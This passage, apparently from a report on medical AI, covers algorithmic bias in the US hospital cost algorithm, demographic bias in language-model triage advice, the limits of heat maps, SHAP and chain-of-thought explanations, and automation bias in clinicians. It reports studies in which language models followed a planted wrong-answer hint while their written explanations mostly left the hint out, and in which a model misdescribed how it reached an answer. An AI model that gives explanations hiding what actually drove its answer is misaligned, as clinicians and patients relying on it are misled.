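Even a model that predicts its target accurately can do harm if the target is wrong. The best-known case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited it at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

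The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically put patients in the top 3% of scores forward for the programme. It also referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could decide to enrol them. The researchers compared how sick Black and White patients with the same score were. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

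This happened because developers had trained the algorithm to predict patients' costs. Claims databases record costs but not how much help a patient needs, and sicker people tend to cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would therefore still rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

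The algorithm looked fair when judged on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would therefore have passed it.

The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each had to predict, to see how much that choice mattered. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

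| Trained to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness rather than cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its top group, but made it modestly worse at finding expensive patients. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients in the original algorithm's top group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

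The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data, and the researchers hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

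In response, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, that October either to show that it did not discriminate or to stop using it (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Five years later, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024).

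### Groups missing from the data

Training reduces a model's total error, and a small group contributes little to the total. Suppose developers test a skin cancer detector on 1,000 people with melanoma, of whom 950 have light skin and 50 have dark skin. It catches 90% of the cancers on light skin and 60% of those on dark skin. The overall sensitivity is 88.5%, and a hospital that sees only this figure has no reason to suspect the gap. Even if the developers report the groups separately, 50 patients are too few for a precise estimate. The true sensitivity on dark skin could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

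Bailo and colleagues report that imaging and prediction models have missed disease more often in some groups, including ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies in which models that predict death in intensive care, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks performed worse for poorer patients. More varied training data usually narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Wong and colleagues, however, found no major differences in the new sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis.

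### Unequal advice from language models

A language model is trained on text about many kinds of patients, and it can learn unintended associations between a patient's background and a diagnosis or treatment. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's background. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) applies this method to cases of children in emergency departments, changing one detail at a time, such as race, language or insurance.

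Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models sometimes recommended different treatment for the same condition solely because of the patient's background.

Different advice for different groups of patients can be appropriate. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025), ten models produced 136,000 answers about patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control group, and 1.49 times as high for patients on low incomes. Mental illness is more common among people who are homeless or poor, so asking about it may be good care. But the recommendation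 could also lead a doctor to attribute a homeless man's stomach pain to anxiety when he has an ulcer.

A patient's sex can greatly change a language model's triage advice. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Qi Han Wong (2026) described a patient with a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency department but only 6.7% of young women. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

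Wong's explanation is that the models used the patient's sex to judge which diagnosis was most likely, then based the urgency on that diagnosis. Sex is a legitimate clue to a diagnosis, but a patient may need emergency care because of a less likely condition that would be dangerous to miss. The experiment tested one set of symptoms on models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the gap may differ for other symptoms or newer models.

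Chinese models are affected as well as American ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three and found that their output varied with patients' sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, and less often with their education.

### Is a machine's bias easier to correct than a doctor's?

Human care is unequal too. *Counterfactual Auditing* cites several studies in which American emergency departments' urgency ratings differed by patients' sex, race, language and insurance. One could therefore reply to all the evidence above that software at least lets people measure and correct its bias.

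Bias is generally easier to measure in a model than in a doctor. A researcher can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the patient. A doctor would soon notice the repetition, and her real patients differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Obermeyer argues that buyers and regulators can judge an algorithm without knowing how it works, by checking whether its output predicts what it should, overall and in each group. Such a check may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for finding a less biased target for the algorithm to predict in the health-cost case, using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

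Measurement, however, requires a reliable record of who was ill, and the sepsis case shows how much the results depend on how the illness is defined. It also requires data that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. People must also agree on what counts as fair. The health-cost algorithm met one definition of fairness, equal accuracy about cost, but did not give equal help to equally sick people. Some definitions of fairness also cannot all be met at once.

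Correction is harder to count on. The 84% reduction came from changing one target, and that repair would reach every hospital using the product faster than any training course could change doctors' behavior. Bailo and colleagues report that many other technical fixes reduce accuracy or move the errors to another group. A language model has no single target like cost that developers could replace. Hospitals and companies also have to be willing to make the repair, and both the old sepsis model and the cost-based algorithms stayed in use for years after researchers had published their faults. A biased algorithm can also harm far more patients than one prejudiced doctor. By industry estimates, tools like the health-cost algorithm were scoring about 200 million Americans a year.

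## Does it matter if nobody can see why the system gave its answer?

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-cost algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health, so they did not need to know how it had calculated any single score. A doctor treating a patient cannot make that comparison, because she has only one output and must decide whether to act on it before anyone knows if it is right. Knowing the reason for the output would help her, but many medical AI systems are opaque, meaning that a user cannot find out why the system gave its output.

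### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

A system can be opaque because the company that sells it keeps its workings secret, because the model is too complex for anyone to follow, or because the user lacks the training to understand an explanation that would be clear to a statistician.

When a system is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. The first Epic sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which weights each input and adds up the results, so a hospital's statistician could have read the weights if Epic had published them. Disclosure helps much less when the system is too complex to understand. An image-reading network turns a scan into a score through millions of small calculations, and a doctor who had all the numbers still would not know why a particular scan scored 0.8. Publishing the model is still useful because outside researchers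 could run their own tests on it. Users without the training to understand a published model also need teaching or a clearer display, which help only if the model is understandable.

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes an invented but realistic patient, a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department tired and mildly confused. The triage software rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. She takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the software relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Investigators cannot find out why her confusion counted for so little, and the company that makes the software refuses to reveal how the model weighs its inputs. Even if it did, they might be unable to follow how a complex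 model had combined them.

### Heat maps on images

When a system is complex, developers often add a second program to explain it. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed such explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of the studies.

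Grad-CAM works on networks that contain many small pattern detectors, each responding more strongly to some parts of the image than to others. It calculates how much the score for a diagnosis such as pneumonia would change if each detector responded slightly more. It then adds up the detectors' responses, weighting each by its effect on the score, and displays the total as colours over the scan.

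A heat map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces what the model has learned with random numbers and draws the map again. The scrambled model can no longer recognise pneumonia, so if the original map explained the model, the new one should look different. With some methods, the map barely changed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that other researchers found the opposite problem, in which invisibly small changes to an image could alter the map. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on medical images, and each failed at least one of its criteria. It recommends that developers who want to show where an abnormality is should train software to find it.

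Doctors tend to trust a heat map when the colour falls on the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that this shows only that the map and the tumour overlap. The model may also be using something elsewhere in the image. In one widely used set of brain scans, a program can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour.

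A more direct test is to hide part of the image and see whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with chest X-rays and models that give written answers to questions about images. They divided each X-ray into a grid of up to 256 squares and greyed out one square at a time to measure its effect on the answer. They then compared the results with heat maps of the model's "attention", meaning how strongly it weighted each part of the image internally. For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, the highlighted squares were, if anything, slightly less likely than the others to affect the answer. A third model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the X-ray, yet it still produced a heat map.

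Two older image classifiers did better, with maps that matched radiologists' markings more closely than chance would explain. But beating chance is a weak standard, and only about 21% of the colour in one classifier's maps fell inside the area radiologists had marked.

### Scores for each input

For risk scores based on patient records, the usual explanation is a list showing how much each input raised or lowered the result. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. Suppose a sepsis model gives the following risks, depending on which of two facts about a patient it has:

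| Facts the model has | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| High lactate (a blood test result) | 15% |
| Confusion | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Lactate adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, which averages 20. Confusion adds 5 if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, which averages 15. The two averages add up to the full rise of 35 points, from 5% to 40%.

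The arithmetic is exact, but a doctor could easily misread the result. The two facts add only 15 points separately, and the other 20 appear only when the patient has both, which the list of scores doesn't show. The method also has to estimate what the model would predict without a given fact, usually by filling in values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient would have.

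Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula may fit poorly, and it can change when the copies change. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that both methods can be unstable or misrepresent the model, and that people can manipulate them.

Even a perfectly accurate score of how much each input affected a prediction would describe the model rather than the patient's illness. One hospital model, for example, associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. Knowing this doesn't tell a doctor how to lower that chance, because a negative test presumably doesn't cause readmission.

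### A language model's written reasons

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary words, and many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves the answer. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text is an unreliable record of how the model reached it. The paper cites a study in which researchers traced a model's internal calculations as it added 36 and 59. The model had partly used a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

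Medical researchers often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written reasoning as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the written reasons that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their answers to 100 medical exam questions. Each step of the reasoning had to quote the part of the question it relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. On its own, this is weak evidence that the models didn't rely on the parts they quoted, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could still reach the same answer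 without one.

In another, more worrying experiment, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of cases, while the other two models' almost never did. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could mislead a model in the same way, and the doctor reading the model's explanation might see only a medical argument for that diagnosis. Newer models have replaced all three and may be harder to mislead.

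A system can give a correct answer with an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested 150 exam questions and found that the reasons given for correct answers often had less to do with the answer than the reasons given for wrong ones. Bokov and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite containing errors. Citations from retrieval tools are easier to check, because a doctor can open the source and see whether it supports the claim without knowing how the model works.

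### An experiment with biased models

Explanations are meant to help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this between April 2022 and January 2023 in a randomised vignette study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each written case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

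The clinicians first saw two cases without AI. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A biased model might, for instance, rate pneumonia as likely in every elderly patient. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI |
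|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible range ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A heat map that coloured the wrong part of the X-ray would warn only a clinician who recognised that as a sign of a problem.

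Ud Din and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 51 studies they reviewed. Of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. But only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong output, and only two of those found a benefit. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think, one of them by presenting contrasting arguments. In another study, AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. Most of the reviewed studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, so the review provides little evidence about which explanations work best.

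### Candour towards patients

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opacity would be a problem even if it had no effect on accuracy. Doctors have to justify their decisions, and in their view a doctor cannot justify advice she has no means of understanding. They focus on the duty of candour, a legal duty in the NHS. After a serious safety incident, the healthcare provider must tell the patient the known facts and apologise.

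This duty doesn't require certainty, and doctors often have to tell patients that they don't know why something went wrong. Ibrahim and Hudson think opaque software is different because its design may itself prevent investigators from finding out, whereas after an ordinary mistake they can ask the doctor what she was thinking. They want an explanation of which clinical features produced the output, the system's reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable it is for patients like the one involved. They would demand this of high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency triage, but not of software that predicts missed appointments.

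In the sepsis case, the staff could tell the woman that software had rated her risk as low, that this delayed her care, that her beta-blocker had probably hidden a warning sign, and how often the software misses sepsis. They could not tell her why it had given so little weight to her confusion, so their account would be incomplete but honest. Showing her a list of input scores as the reason would be worse, unless someone had checked that the scores reflected how the model worked, because she would take a guess for a fact. Later sections discuss whether patients have a legal right to a fuller explanation and how they could prove fault in court without one.

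### Validation instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London replies that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They use both drugs because there is good evidence that the drugs work. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning, but trials later showed that this was false. London argues that some patients will die if doctors reject a more accurate system because they cannot understand it. He also doubts that questioning a doctor reveals much, since people can make up reasons for a decision afterwards without realising it.

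Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that current explanation methods are too flawed to reassure a doctor that an individual output is right, so hospitals should rely on thorough testing in many different groups of patients. Developers can still use explanations to look for faults in a model.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals, as the Epic sepsis model's did. Each hospital therefore has to repeat the validation and keep checking. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while most tests of medical AI compare its output with old records. London himself asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes, and many systems now in use would not meet his standard either.

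*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes the middle position that even an approximate explanation can help doctors use a system well and justify what they did. Jabbour's study supports this only slightly. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read directly, rather than use opaque models with approximate explanations. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, a readable model uses a transparent formula to make the decision, while an explained model is still opaque and a separate formula approximates it. Rudin points out that the approximation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the opaque model, nobody would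 need the opaque model. A doctor has no way to tell which cases it gets wrong. Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

The standard example is a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The more accurate model, a neural network, rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. In the records they did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed patients. The researchers instead chose a readable model, in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

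London thinks the network was right about who died under normal care, and that the mistake would instead have been to use it for a different decision without testing it on that decision. He is right that such a test should reveal the problem. But the test could harm patients before revealing the fault, whereas the researchers could find the fault in a readable model by inspecting it.

Readable models also let doctors use what they know about the patient. If the triage software had been a score that added three points for a fast heart rate, a doctor who knew about the beta-blocker could have seen at once that the total was too low.

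Images are harder for Rudin's approach because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Her group has helped develop networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples, so a doctor can see which examples the model matched to each part. The doctor may still decide that the two are not alike in any way that matters.

### A scan reader and a treatment recommendation

How much opacity matters depends on what the system is for. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque program to read mammograms, has tested it on its own patients and continues to monitor it. A radiologist can look at the same image and judge the suspicious spot for herself. A biopsy or later scans will usually show whether the program was right, so the hospital can tell patients how many cancers the program misses and how many false alarms it raises. London's argument is strong here, and a hospital that rejected the program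 for being opaque would probably miss cancers as a result. Rudin's argument would favour a readable program if an equally accurate one existed. Ibrahim and Hudson would still want an account of individual errors, but a second radiologist can provide part of it by checking the image for what the program missed.

An opaque program might recommend how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis. A common rule in the United States is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors disagree about this rule, and that recent trials found no difference in deaths between giving more and giving less fluid after the initial treatment. Researchers have trained programs on hospital records to find the best amount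 for each patient, but most of the evidence for these programs comes from those old records.

Old records cannot validate a treatment recommendation the way biopsies validate a scan reader, because they show what happened to a patient who received two litres of fluid but not what would have happened if she had received one. Doctors may also have given less fluid to patients with weak hearts, who were more likely to die anyway, so a program could wrongly learn that less fluid causes deaths. By London's own standard, the program therefore needs a randomised trial before doctors rely on it. Rudin's case is also stronger here than it was for the mammogram, because the inputs are mostly facts that doctors understand. Developers should at least have to show that the opaque program does better than a readable one.

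A successful trial would show that the program helps patients on average. The doctor treating the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia and heart failure would still need to know whether the heart failure had affected the program's recommendation of a litre of fluid. The doctor could check this without examining the model's inner workings, by entering the same patient without heart failure and seeing whether the recommended amount changes. If it stayed the same, heart failure would have made no difference to this recommendation, and the doctor would have to allow for it herself.

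## Do clinicians catch the machine's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of the machine's mistakes, but in experiments they also abandon correct answers of their own after the software gives a wrong one. The doctor treating the woman with heart failure can test the software's recommendation, but she will do so only if she suspects a problem, and automation bias makes her less likely to suspect one. It can lead her to give a treatment because the software wrongly recommended it, or to miss a disease because the software didn't flag it.

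### Why doctors accept wrong output

People tend to give too much weight to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. If software has already labelled a shadow on a chest X-ray as pneumonia, the radiologist starts from that diagnosis, looks for signs that fit it, and may not adjust her judgment enough when she finds signs that don't.

Accepting the label also saves effort. To check it properly, she would have to read the X-ray as if the software weren't there, which takes as long as it would without the software. If thirty more X-rays are waiting, she has a strong reason to look only briefly.

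A clinician who has checked an AI's last 200 labels and found them all correct has little reason to expect an error in the next one, so a brief check seems safe. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe this complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no better protected from it than beginners. Doctors may not notice their own complacency. The review cites a 2023 experiment in which automation bias was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using AI, yet everyone interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

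Relying on software can also reduce errors. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 85 of 100 cases and the software is right in 95. If she accepted every answer, she would make 5 errors instead of 15. She would do better still only if overruling the software corrected more errors than it introduced. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice. Frequent false alarms, like those from the sepsis models, can encourage this aversion.

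### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, as copied by MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

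Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average effect.

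As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The course may have reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. A later section discusses *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested warning cues as another remedy.

The trial also had no group working without AI. The physicians with unaltered advice had help on all six cases, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the other group missing that help on some cases, rather than from the errors doing harm. Jabbour's study, described in the previous section, did include unaided cases, and a biased model pushed clinicians' accuracy well below their unaided level.

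### Would a colleague mislead them as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong advice from a colleague also misleads doctors. If they are right, Qazi's trial shows that bad advice does harm but reveals little about machines in particular. To separate the two explanations, a trial could add a control group that received the same errors in the same words but believed a colleague had written them. If this group did just as badly, the cause would be a general willingness to take advice. If it did better, the difference would measure the extra trust doctors place in a machine.

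Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but with less training. Each participant diagnosed eight cases that came with advice, and the advice was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

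Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups of physicians, and labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but this didn't stop them from following it. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, and another 28% resisted it both times. Among the other physicians, 42% were misled both times and 17% resisted both times. The wrong advice was especially misleading when the disease was in a part of the X-ray that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart.

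These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for short pieces of advice about X-rays. But a language model can argue fluently for its answer, which might persuade doctors more than a label does, and attitudes may have changed since 2021. In a follow-up experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so we can't tell from it whether they would also have followed wrong advice more readily when it came from AI.

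Doctors may meet far more errors from software than from colleagues, even if both kinds are equally misleading. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, and the two can discuss it. Software may give advice on every case before the doctor has formed a view, and one fault in it can mislead every doctor who uses it.

### Right answers gained and lost

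Studies that report only average accuracy can hide automation bias. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and the median time fell by 18.3%. This is a large benefit, but readers can't tell from the average whether the AI also caused some new errors.

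Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the two separately. They built CORA, a retrieval tool that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

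Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall. All 110 corrections were on questions where CORA was right, so simply reconsidering their answers probably explains little of the gain.

The researchers used two measures of how well physicians decided when to rely on CORA:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which she switched to CORA's answer. Physicians did so in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%.
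- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer. Physicians did so in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

Someone who always knew when to rely on CORA would score 100% on both. Always accepting its answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and never accepting it would score the reverse. The physicians therefore neither trusted nor dismissed CORA blindly. They missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have done better on average by accepting every answer.

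Both measures changed greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept her own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. They had read the cited text, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and it still misled them, even though citations are easier to check than a model's reasoning. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without justifying the answer, for instance if it recommends the drug for adults and the patient is a child.

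The percentages in the bottom row come from only 48 decisions. The plausible range is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, so a physician who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. To test whether the citations caused the switches, researchers would have to attach good, irrelevant or no citations to the same wrong answer.

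### Mistakes on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger effect among radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

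| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. In a smaller experiment on brain scans, experience seemed to protect the most experienced readers fully. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that when AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

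Software can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. They also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often, which suggests they took the absence of a mark as a sign that the image was normal.

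When the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the women, up from 21% before. The marks may have helped because the tool also shows a suspicion score for each one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged when working alone. The AI gave its marks scores of only 10% to 35%, and just two readers flagged the mammogram with these on screen. Dratsch has suggested showing such probabilities as a safeguard, according to RSNA. But a score can't help a reader find a cancer that the software hasn't marked.

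A clinician who changes an answer after seeing AI output isn't necessarily showing automation bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their ratings after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their own judgment. When their confidence changed but their rating didn't, the main reason was trust in the AI.

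### Estimates from tissue samples

The mammography suggestions came from researchers rather than a real AI system. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working system that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of genetic test requires.

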